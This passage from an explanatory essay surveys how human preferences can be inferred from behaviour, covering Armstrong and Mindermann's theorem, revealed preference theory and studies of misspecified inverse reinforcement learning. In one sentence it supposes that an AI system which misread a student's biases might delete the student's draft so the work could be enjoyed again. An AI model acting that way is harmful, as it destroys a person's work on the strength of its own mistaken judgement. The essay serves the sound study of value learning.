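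Nandi's main example is Bob, who is on a diet and has a sweet tooth. Eating sugar scores 5 for liking, 20 for wanting and −10 for approving. A program that learns only from his behaviour will conclude that he prefers to eat sugar. Nandi suggests measuring liking from facial expressions and approval from what people say, so that the program can use a conflict between the measures as a sign that it may be wrong. One of Nandi's rules for combining the scores, which gives weight to the lowest, favours a situation in which Bob never sees the sugar.

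Separating liking, wanting and approving would prevent the common mapping error of treating an action as complete evidence of what someone prefers, but it would not prevent a source error. The woman may want lunch and disapprove of eating it, but she could disapprove because of her religion or because of a diet she started on Monday. Nandi also supports the division by giving an example of every combination of the three. These examples show that the three can diverge, but not that they usually do.

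A third approach divides the processes that choose actions. Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, summarises a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan that describes three of them:

- The *model-based* system works out what each action would lead to and chooses the best result.
- The *model-free* or habitual system stores how well an action has worked before and repeats what worked. If an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese and someone then poisons the cheese, this system keeps pressing.
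- The *Pavlovian* system automatically approaches good things and avoids bad ones. An animal governed by it will run towards food even when an experimenter has arranged for the food to move away as it approaches.

The poisoned cheese example suggests a test for habit. If we make an outcome worthless and the person keeps acting as before, the action probably came from habit. This test would keep a colleague from inferring that someone who has skipped lunch for years must still have a reason to. The example doesn't show whether observers apply such a test in practice.

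The division also raises a difficulty for the commenter, who lists habits among the sources of preferences, whereas Dayan's scheme places them in the mapping. The rats that pressed a lever for the visual cue could fit either description. Rigoli and Lennon say the rats had acquired a new preference for the cue, but the rats might instead have stored a high value for the cue and never updated it after the sugar water made them ill. Observers may therefore agree on everything a person will do when a habit outlives its original purpose, but still disagree about whether the habit reflects a preference or a failure to act on one.

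Muehlhauser tentatively suggests that, on reflection, he would accept only the model-based system's preferences as his own values. He also relays a warning from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that love and friendship might belong to the other two systems. One reader doubted that the systems are separate enough to accept one's preferences without the others', because an elaborate plan can include a step that the planner does not understand and repeats only because it worked last time.

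The last proposal, from the online essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, is that when people talk about giving AI systems "human values", the phrase should mean the evolved mental machinery that people share and that underlies their moral intuitions. This machinery gives only a *partial ordering*, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. It provides clear guidance on whether an AI should kill everyone, but almost none on the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

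The essay argues that an evolutionary account should also supply a theory of errors, which would predict when people's inclinations mislead them because conditions have changed since those inclinations evolved. For example, a strong desire for sugar can lead to diabetes where sugar is plentiful. An observer with such a theory would be less likely to mistake a person's craving for a considered judgement about what is good for them, or a local custom for something that all human beings value. But the theory would rarely help explain why one woman missed lunch, because fast days and personal routines vary from person to person.

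The proposal's reach also depends on how much evolution fixed in advance. In an online discussion, *Could you clarify what you mean by values not being "hack after evolutionary hack"?*, a defender of the opposing view holds that people mostly learn their values from simple signals and that genes do not specify them in detail. If so, people's shared values would owe a good deal to most people having similar experiences, and someone with a very different upbringing might not share them.

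## What behaviour alone cannot determine

When the colleague weighed illness, fasting and habit, he already knew how often each leads to a missed lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who has no such knowledge of how wants turn into actions. Their observer does know exactly what a person would do in every situation, so he would learn nothing by watching for longer.

### The theorem

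Let $\pi$ be the person's policy and $R$ a reward function whose scores lie between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains everything that comes between wanting and doing, including the person's intelligence, forgetfulness and biases. An explanation of the person is a pair $(p, R)$, and it fits the observed policy if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, there is a planner that returns $\pi$ when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$.

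Behaviour rules out some planners, such as one that makes everybody eat lunch every day, but it cannot rule out any reward function. The woman who never eats lunch may want lunch more than anything else, if her planner always makes her skip it.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is harmless, because doubling all of someone's rewards, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change how they rank outcomes. The second is that two reward functions can rank outcomes differently but recommend the same actions in one environment. If the person is perfectly rational, an observer can tell the two functions apart by watching the person in enough other environments. Unknown irrationality creates a worse ambiguity, because the theorem holds however many environments the policy covers.

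The same gap appears if the observer works with probabilities. To use Bayes' rule, he needs to know how likely the policy would be under each reward function:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The last term is the probability the observer assigns to each planner before seeing any behaviour. The observer needs it to compute the sum but can't get it from the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of David Hume's principle that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

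### Three explanations of a man eating cake

The theorem matters more because some of the unwanted explanations are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three that are very easy to construct, which they call *degenerate* pairs. Suppose a man eats a slice of cake every evening but none at breakfast. The table gives his score for eating the cake and for leaving it under each explanation.

| Explanation | Evening: eat, leave | Breakfast: eat, leave | How he chooses |
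|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the scores |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever he does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the highest score |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for whatever he does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lowest score |

In the indifferent explanation, the man wants nothing and his actions serve no goal. In the greedy explanation, he is perfectly rational and everything he does is exactly what he wants. The anti-greedy explanation reverses both parts of the greedy one, so he hates everything he does but does it because he is perfectly bad at getting what he wants.

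To write this formally, let $R_\pi(s,a)$ be 1 if the person takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner $p_g$ picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so $p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Two minus signs cancel, which gives

$$(-p_g)(-R_\pi) = p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$$

The three explanations predict the same behaviour from the man, but what would help him depends on which one is true. Bringing him a second slice would please him if he is greedy, harm him if he is anti-greedy, and make no difference to him if he is indifferent.

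Hedging also has limits. The *regret* of a course of action is how much worse it turns out than the best one available. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the regret at least half as large as it could be. For example, suppose the helper must either serve the cake or withhold it, and one choice is worth 1 to the man and the other −1. The wrong choice has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected score of 0 and an expected regret of 1, and no other method guarantees less regret.

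### Why simpler explanations are no better

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The rule seems to suit this case, since it is absurd to explain a man's choice of an ordinary dessert by saying that he hates everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

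Any explanation that fits must already contain the policy, because applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy. The policy can therefore be more complex than the explanation only by the few instructions that apply one to the other. We can also build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few more instructions, such as "do this regardless" or "score this as 1 and take the highest score". So for every explanation $(p, R)$ that fits,

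$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p, R) + c$$

Here $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner and $c$ is a small constant. The same inequality holds for the other two pairs. A degenerate pair only has to specify what the man does, while the explanation we want also has to specify how much of his behaviour reflects his wants.

The size of $c$ depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the single digit 0 stands for the true explanation and every other explanation takes a million digits. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore define a *c-reasonable* language as one in which turning any explanation into a degenerate pair, or into its double negative, adds at most $c$ to the length of the program. They prove that in such a language all three degenerate pairs are at most $c$ longer than the shortest explanation. They also prove that $(p, R)$ and its double negative $(-p, -R)$ differ in length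 by at most $c$, so every sensible account of a person has an opposite that is about as simple. There is no agreed test for whether a language is reasonable, so the acceptable size of $c$ is a matter of judgement.

Two explanations that are about as simple as each other can still differ slightly in length. A common version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for every extra binary digit in its program, so a ten-digit difference would favour the shorter explanation over its opposite by about a thousand to one. But the favoured explanation need not be true. A program that finds the highest score is usually as long as one that finds the lowest, and if a programming language happens to make one of them shorter, that is not evidence of whether the man likes cake.

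The remaining step is a conjecture by Armstrong and Mindermann that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, Occam's razor would favour the wrong answers. They can't prove the conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, and a good definition would come close to solving the whole problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a reasonable explanation of behaviour would have to contain a great deal of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each kind of purchase and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary. When the psychologists Slovic and Tversky asked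 people about a well-known puzzle concerning gambles, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Each choice about what counts as rational adds information that the policy does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann also point to philosophers' long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality, which they consider suggestive but not conclusive.

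If the conjecture is false, Occam's razor might favour a reasonable explanation over the three degenerate ones, but it would still give no principled way to choose between that explanation and its opposite.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly all of its complexity in either the planner or the reward function. But we could combine the pairs, for example by treating the man as indifferent on some days and greedy on others, until the planner and the reward function were about equally complex.

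### Values as files on a disk

One reader of Armstrong's post thought the mathematics proved too little. The reader argued that it never connects "values" with anything in the real world, so no evidence could ever show that humans do not value paperclips. The reader compared values to files on a computer's disk. A physicist who simulated every particle in the computer would never need to mention files, but anyone who wants a quick and roughly accurate prediction of what the computer will do should think in terms of files and folders. Replacing "values" with "files" throughout the argument seems to prove that computers have no files.

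The comparison is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the theorem that preferences are unreal. Something can be real and useful at one level of description even if a more detailed description can leave it out. But the reader's rule for finding values is an extra assumption. It says that the action a person takes serves their values better than most other possible actions.

In the cake example, this rule excludes the anti-greedy explanation, in which the man always takes the worst action, and the indifferent one, in which all actions are equally good to him. The third degenerate explanation, the greedy one, satisfies the rule perfectly because it gives the highest score to whatever he does. The rule would therefore need a further condition to allow for mistakes. The reader admits that the rule is rough and that somebody would still have to define a "possible action".

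Usefulness does not supply this condition. A shorter, less exact description of the man's behaviour would be more useful than a list of everything he does, but we can turn that description into a degenerate pair too, with the same few instructions. Armstrong thinks disputes like this one are largely about emphasis. One side says the conclusion needs an assumption, and the other replies that the assumption is obviously true.

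### Adding the three sources

The commenter's three sources seem to add some structure to what a person wants. We can write the reward function as the sum of a bodily, a cultural and a personal part:

$$R = R_P + R_C + R_I$$

The planner receives only the total, so behaviour can depend only on the total. If eating cake scores 0.6, the body could contribute all of it, or the body could contribute 0.1 and a family tradition 0.5, or the body 0.9 and a cultural disapproval of sweets −0.3. Whatever bodily and cultural parts we choose, the personal part can make up the difference. Dividing each of $n$ unknown scores into three parts raises the number of unknowns from $n$ to $3n$ without adding any constraints. Even an observer who knew the planner exactly could not divide the total.

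He could make progress by restricting what each part depends on. For instance, he could assume that the bodily part depends only on hunger and the cultural part only on whether it is a fast day. He could then learn something about culture by comparing equally hungry people on fast days and ordinary days. But the assumption would be wrong if hunger changes how much a person cares about the fast.

The theorem is less of an obstacle to working out what made the difference on a particular day. A complete policy specifies what the woman does on fast days and ordinary days, whether she is sick or well. Anyone who had it would know that she would have eaten today if there had been no fast. A real observer has seen her on only a few days, but more data of the right kind can fill that gap. Even the complete policy does not determine whether the fast changed what she wanted or only what she did.

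### Wanting to be polite or being held back

We can model a cultural influence as part of either the reward function or the planner. For example, a hungry host might eat his cake at once when he is alone but always let a guest eat first. Waiting scores 0 in the invented figures below.

| Explanation | Eating first when alone | Eating first with a guest | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to be polite | 0.6 | −0.4 | Takes the highest score |
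| A norm holds him back | 0.6 | 0.6 | Takes the highest score among the actions the norm allows |

If the norm forbids eating before a guest, the host behaves the same way whether he wants to be polite or the norm holds him back. The two explanations differ in whether he gets what he wants. If he wants to be polite, he does, and a friend who talked him out of his manners would leave him worse off. If the norm holds him back, he gives up 0.6 every time he has company, and the friend might leave him better off.

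The commenter places culture among the inputs, as a source of preferences, while the second explanation places it in the mapping. Suppose an observer says that the host waits because of his upbringing and therefore wants his guest to eat first. Both accounts agree that upbringing is the source. The observer has made no error if the host wants to be polite, but if the norm merely holds the host back, the observer has inferred the wrong preference from the right source, which is a mapping error. Watching the host cannot show which is true, so the line between preference domain and mapping is itself a normative assumption.

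Personal history raises the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss manipulative advertising, which can lead a seller to conclude that people really like a product because they buy it. Suppose an advertisement gets the man to buy cake every Friday. We could say that he is still rational and has acquired a new preference for Friday cake, or that his preferences are unchanged and the advertisement has overridden them. Armstrong and Mindermann define an override as putting someone in a situation where their behaviour has high regret according to their own reward function. This definition captures the difference well, but we can apply it only after deciding which reward function is the man's own.

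### Defining preference by choice

*Revealed preference theory* can avoid such decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, and so remove mental states from the study of preferences. On this view, if the host lets his guest eat first, he prefers to let his guest eat first, and there is nothing more to find out about his preference.

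In the theorem's terms, this comes close to adopting the greedy explanation in advance, except that economists also require a person's choices to be consistent. For example, someone who chooses $x$ over $y$ should not choose $y$ over $x$ on another occasion when both are available. If the choices are consistent, economists can represent the person's preferences numerically and use that representation to predict choices they have not yet seen.

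The drawback of this theory is that a person who chooses consistently cannot make a mistake. It implies that a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day prefers smoking. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the theory as an often reasonable approximation, but they object that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen also objected that a choice can depend on the set of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket and eats nothing, but would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. If we infer her preferences directly from these choices, she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. Drawing on Sen, the encyclopedia adds that people's choices reflect their commitments to traditions, conventions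 and moral ideas as well as their own welfare, so a single notion of preference can't be closely tied to both choice and welfare. For example, a woman who chooses to fast shows her commitment to the fast, but we cannot conclude that going hungry is good for her.

Behaviour also depends on beliefs, which may be false. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers from this that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what Sam will eat next.

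The philosopher Johanna Thoma tries to defend the theory against such cases in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). Thoma concedes that economists have to consider some mental states when they describe a person's options, but holds that preferences can still be patterns of choice. As Beck explains the proposal, the description of an option should match the person's beliefs about it and include any feature that would change the person's choice if they believed it to be present or absent. On this account, Sam chose what Sam took to be avocado cream. Erna is consistent because taking the last apple and taking an apple when an orange remains are different options.

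Beck replies that the second requirement reintroduces motives under another name. The simplest reason a feature would change someone's choice is that the person cares about it. We have to find out what motivates Erna before we can tell that "last in the basket" belongs in the description and "on the left side of the basket" does not.

Beck's criticism seems right about explanation, though an economist who only wants to forecast how much fruit a dinner party will eat may not need to know why people leave the last apple. But Thoma's amendment would not restore the full notion of a mistake. With it, we can say that Sam had a false belief, but we must still say that the smoker who knows exactly what is in the packet prefers to smoke. It also cannot distinguish the polite host from the host who holds back because of a norm, since both choose the same thing under the same description.

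The disagreement also affects prediction. Beck discusses Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, to keep calm. If we have watched her only on ordinary days, the rule that she always prefers coffee fits every choice we have seen. But the rule is false as a claim about the process behind those choices, and it will wrongly predict coffee before her next important meeting. Similarly, the colleague who mistakes a fast for a bad stomach has a false explanation that fits the behaviour while the fast lasts.

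### Choosing a few assumptions

Despite their theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of assumptions would let data determine the rest. These would need to be stronger than a preference for simplicity, which is too weak, but weaker than the usual assumption that people act rationally apart from random mistakes, which leaves out systematic errors.

One possible way to infer what a person wants is to look at how they reach a decision. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing as though he holds those cards. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. The reward functions behind these two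 explanations are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and match the bet when that chance is above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and match the bet when it is below half. Reading the code would settle which version she is only if the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. With a human Alice, we would have to find the corresponding parts of her brain and decide what they represent. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such everyday tests already rely on many normative assumptions.

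Armstrong bases his research programme on the assumption that preferences are found in people's mental models. He also counts judgements that an action was a mistake, but not judgements that arise only in extreme situations, such as under the influence of drugs or after brain surgery. Since a person's judgements often conflict, he gives more weight to the stronger ones and adjusts the result using people's views about their own preferences. If a man wants cake but wishes he didn't, Armstrong would take both facts into account.

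This gives us a way to decide where the host's politeness belongs. If he imagines eating first and finds the scene rude and unpleasant, it belongs in his reward function. If he imagines the scene with pleasure but cannot bring himself to reach for the plate, it belongs in his planner. The answer is only as reliable as the assumption, and many hosts would probably have both reactions.

Some readers objected to the programme's foundations. One pointed out that it takes a side in a philosophical dispute, because it builds values out of people's own attitudes and allows for no moral truth that most people might have missed. Another observed that such a method leaves no further "actual preferences" to check its results against. Armstrong largely accepts this, and describes his method as constructing a person's preferences instead of discovering them. He aims for an adequate result and expects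 different reasonable starting points to give somewhat different answers.

### If the observer knows the mapping

The difficulty is much smaller for an observer who knows how wants turn into actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains what he could then recover. Suppose that people choose by the formula that Evans and colleagues used, with $\alpha = 1$, so that the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of action $a$ in situation $s$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total value of the action, which combines its immediate reward with the value of what is likely to follow. Taking logarithms gives the difference in value between any two actions:

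$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s)$$

If the man now eats cake on only 73% of evenings, eating it is worth about one point more to him than leaving it, as with the woman's lunch. The double negative is no longer possible, because the formula makes better actions more likely.

The immediate rewards remain partly unknown. Assume that the observer also knows where each action leads and how much the person discounts the future, with a reward one step away worth $\beta$ times as much as a reward now. Econometricians proved in 2002 that two reward functions $r$ and $\tilde{r}$ then lead to the same behaviour exactly when they are related by

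$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,E[\Phi(s')]$$

$\Phi$ can be any bounded function that gives a number to each situation, $s'$ is the next situation, and $E$ is the average over possible next situations. For example, let $\beta$ be 0.9, and let $\Phi$ be 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The new reward function adds 10 points to $r$ for anything the man does in the kitchen and subtracts 9 for going there. Ten points one step later are worth 9 now, so the changes cancel and he behaves as before.

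An observer can remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every situation. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the researcher took the cost of a new engine as known and estimated the other rewards relative to it. For the man with the cake, we could set the reward for leaving it alone to zero in every situation. Kang calls this step a normalisation because it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent.

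The choice of zero point can still matter if circumstances change. The original and altered reward functions both fit everything the man did while the kitchen door was unlocked. Suppose somebody locks it, so that he stays in the hall whenever he tries to go through. Under the altered function, he still loses 9 points for trying but no longer gains 10 by arriving, so it predicts that he will almost never touch the handle. The original function has no penalty for trying, so it does not predict this.

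## What happens when the assumed mapping is wrong

Kang's observer could recover most of a person's rewards because he knew the formula for how the person chose. Real observers have to assume a formula, and it is never exactly right. To find out how much this matters, researchers use mathematical models and simulated people. Because they set the simulated person's preferences themselves, they can measure how far the inferred preferences are from the true ones.

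### How a lapse comes to look like a preference

The formula that Kang and Evans and colleagues used is called *noisy rationality* or *Boltzmann rationality*. It allows for random mistakes, with serious ones less likely than minor ones, but not for mistakes that consistently go in the same direction.

Suppose lunch is worth one point more to the woman than no lunch, and $\alpha = 1$, so she eats on 73% of the days when she thinks about it. On half of all working days, however, she is so busy that she forgets. She therefore eats on only 36.6% of days. A colleague who assumes noisy rationality works out the value of lunch as

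$$\log \frac{0.366}{0.634} \approx -0.55$$

He concludes that she would rather not eat. If he started out thinking the true value and this wrong one were equally likely, after twenty typical days he would think the wrong one was about 340 times as likely as the true one.

Random slips distort the inference less. If she tossed a coin on her busy days instead of forgetting, she would eat on 62% of days, and her colleague would infer a value of 0.47, which is too low but has the right sign. A colleague who knew how often she forgets could correct for it and recover the true value of one point.

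An observer who assumes the wrong bias can also infer the wrong preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who attributes the lateness to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An AI system that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

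### Which errors the standard assumptions tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines the three assumptions that researchers use most: perfect rationality, noisy rationality, and *maximal causal entropy*, under which people seek reward but also gain something from keeping their actions unpredictable. Skalse and Abate give the observer unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the behavioural assumption or from ambiguity that no amount of data can remove.

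A wrong assumption can be counted as tolerable if it always leads to a reward function that is close enough to the true one. The weaker test of "close enough" is that both functions have the same best policies, and the stricter test is that they rank all policies in the same order.

For example, suppose the woman likes curry best, then soup, and likes going without lunch least. The soup counter is round a corner and she rarely notices it, so she has curry on 60% of days, nothing on 30% and soup on 10%. Her colleague assumes noisy rationality and correctly infers that curry is her favourite, which satisfies the weaker test. But he also infers that she prefers no lunch to soup, which fails the stricter one and means he will bring her nothing when the curry runs out.

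Under the weaker test, noisy rationality tolerates any true mapping in which people choose the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. The forgetful woman meets this condition if she forgets on fewer than about 32% of days. Under the stricter test, noisy rationality tolerates only a wrong value of $\alpha$. If her colleague assumes $\alpha$ is 3 when it is 1, he will infer values a third of their true size, but in the right order. Maximal causal entropy also tolerates only one error under the stricter test, a wrong weight on unpredictability.

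The assumption that people are perfectly rational is not robust to any error under either test. It fails the stricter test even when it is true, because someone who always takes the best option never reveals how they rank the others.

None of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about where actions lead. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. It proves that, however small either error is, none of the three assumptions can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would still give nearly correct results, but left the question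 for later work.

In the kitchen example, a tiny error about how the man discounts future rewards can lead to a large error about what he wants. Suppose he values a reward one step away at 0.91 of its present worth, but the observer assumes 0.90. If the altered reward function's bonus for being in the kitchen is enlarged to 1,000 points and its penalty for going there to 900, the two still cancel at 0.90, so the observer cannot rule the function out. At the man's real rate, the bonus is worth 910 points when he sets out, so the function implies a 10-point liking for the kitchen that he does not have. With a bonus of 100,000 and a penalty of 90,000, the false liking would be 1,000 points.

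Small errors in the record of behaviour can do similar damage. Under noisy rationality, someone who values lunch at 0.01 eats it on 50.25% of days, and someone who values it at −0.01 eats it on 49.75%. An observer could easily mistake one for the other, though their preferences are opposite. The mistake would not matter much if both people were nearly indifferent, but it could be serious for a very careless person with a strong preference, who behaves in the same way.

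These theorems describe the worst case. They prove that no guarantee exists if people might have any reward function at all, but they do not show how large the error usually is. Skalse and Abate note that an observer might avoid some of the problems by ruling out certain reward functions in advance, provided the true one is not among them. Fixing the reward of one action in every situation, as in the bus-engine study, would exclude the strange kitchen function.

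### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too began with a bad case. They measure the error in the assumed mapping by its *KL divergence* from the true one, which is zero when both give every action the same probability. They prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small divergence can make the squared distance between the inferred and true preferences more than half its largest possible value.

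Their example can be restated using portions of food. A diner can fill her plate to any level, and an observer wants to know how much she likes to eat. She likes tiny portions, but she is a billion times more likely to fill the plate exactly to the brim than noisy rationality predicts. If the range of levels that counts as "exactly" is narrow enough, she will still hardly ever do this, so noisy rationality describes her behaviour almost perfectly. But if the observer has only seen her fill one plate, and it was full to the brim, he will infer that she loves large portions.

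Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because someone has to design the quirk around the very actions in the data. They also prove that the error stays in proportion under a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that as a preference grows steadily stronger, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making the chocolate better should not make them switch. When the condition holds for both the true and the assumed mapping,

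$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \leq \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred preferences, written as lists of numbers, and $D$ is the average divergence in the situations the person meets. The constant $c$ measures how strongly behaviour depends on preferences. If $D$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.5, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. If $c$ is 0.01 instead, the limit rises to 2, which may be too high to be useful.

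Some sensible behaviour breaks the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when the unknown number is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They also derive upper limits on the divergence that particular biases cause, but these can be very loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount rates of 0.97 and 0.98, the limit is about 167, when even a divergence of 1 would be large.

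Their experiments support the optimistic view more directly. Simulated people headed for either a distant goal or a nearer stopping place worth less, on a grid where 30% of moves went astray. Some underestimated the risk of going astray, and others gave too little weight to the future. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually as these biases became stronger. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as the researchers made the assumed mapping more like the players' behaviour.

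In each experiment the observer had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. This probably explains much of the contrast with Skalse and Abate, who allow people to want anything. A colleague who knows that the woman likes food and wonders only how much she likes curry is more like the observer in the *Lunar Lander* experiment.

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers greatly but not the person's ranking. Two functions with tiny rewards can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite orders. They add that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether people usually satisfy strong log-concavity.

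### Adding human failings to the model

Researchers were already trying to improve the mapping before anyone proved these theorems. In 2016, Evans and colleagues published the model in which people walk across a grid of streets and may give in to temptation near a donut shop. These people can have false beliefs, and they discount the future *hyperbolically*, so a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value.

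This kind of discounting makes people change their minds. Suppose $k$ is 1 and each step is a day. A person choosing between \$100 today and \$110 tomorrow compares discounted values of 100 and 55, and takes the \$100. If the same choice is still 30 days away, the values are 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the \$110 but takes the \$100 when the day comes.

A *Naive* person does not foresee that she will give in to temptation. Alice, who is Naive, sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is *Sophisticated*, meaning that she correctly predicts what she will do when she smells the donuts, so she takes a longer route that avoids them.

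Evans and colleagues infer preferences, beliefs and biases together. Their program uses Bayes' rule to find which of many combinations of these best explain a walk. From Alice's walk it infers that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must like the café more than the donut shop, or she would not have set out for it, but not enough to resist the donuts. Beth's walk is harder to interpret if a noodle shop on her route is closed, because she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

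The researchers then showed such walks to people. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was familiar with the streets and had previously chosen the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of both walks, with Alice giving in to it and Beth avoiding it. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, and they suggested false beliefs or a liking for a particular donut shop more often than temptation. For each walk, the program and the people had the same three leading explanations.

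But Alice and Beth are fictional, so the judges could not check their answers against anyone's actual preferences. The agreement between the judges and the program does not show that either is right. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

### Learning the biases from data

The method in that study works only for biases that its designers thought to include. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They still needed some assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They assumed that a person plans the same way on many similar tasks, then tested two further assumptions. In one version, the person's preferences on some of the tasks are already known. In the other, the person is close to rational, so the program starts with a rational planner and adjusts it.

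The researchers simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small maps with rewards in a few squares. Some were rational, some were Naive or Sophisticated about temptation, some were short-sighted, and some were too confident or too cautious about the risk of moving in the wrong direction. Half of the twelve also made random slips. For each method, they worked out the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it would earn.

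| Simulated person | Assume perfect rationality | Assume noisy rationality | Learn planner from known rewards | Adjust a rational planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% |
| Naive, with random slips | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Overconfident, with random slips | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

Learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming one. But all four methods in the table used a neural network that could only approximate planning, which itself reduced performance. An observer who correctly assumed rationality and used an exact planner obtained 98% of the possible reward from the rational person's behaviour, compared with 87% for the planner learned from known rewards.

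The exact planner also did surprisingly well when its assumption was false. It scored 88% to 99% for the five kinds of biased people who made no random slips, but only 9% for unbiased people who made random slips. This seems to contradict the lunch example, in which a systematic lapse did more harm than a random one. The maps probably explain the difference. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is, and an observer who knows its location can earn most of the reward.

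Another comparison shows that good predictions do not require correct preferences. When the program started without a rational planner, it correctly predicted 72% of the rational person's moves on new maps, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, earning 3% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the moves and earned 98%. (Often several moves were equally good, which made any particular one hard to predict.)

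The researchers chose the biases, their strength and the maps, so the percentages do not measure how often real people make such errors or how much harm the errors do. On maps where biased people never reached the best square, the exact planner might have failed badly. A simulation also cannot include biases that nobody has thought of, which are the kind that learning from data is supposed to catch. Shah and colleagues add that their assumption that a person plans the same way across many tasks is very strong, since people may have separate rules of thumb for different activities.

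### People who are still learning

All of these studies treat the mapping as fixed while the observer watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like. Their example is a viewer who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. A recommendation system that takes her early choices at face value may infer that she loves variety.

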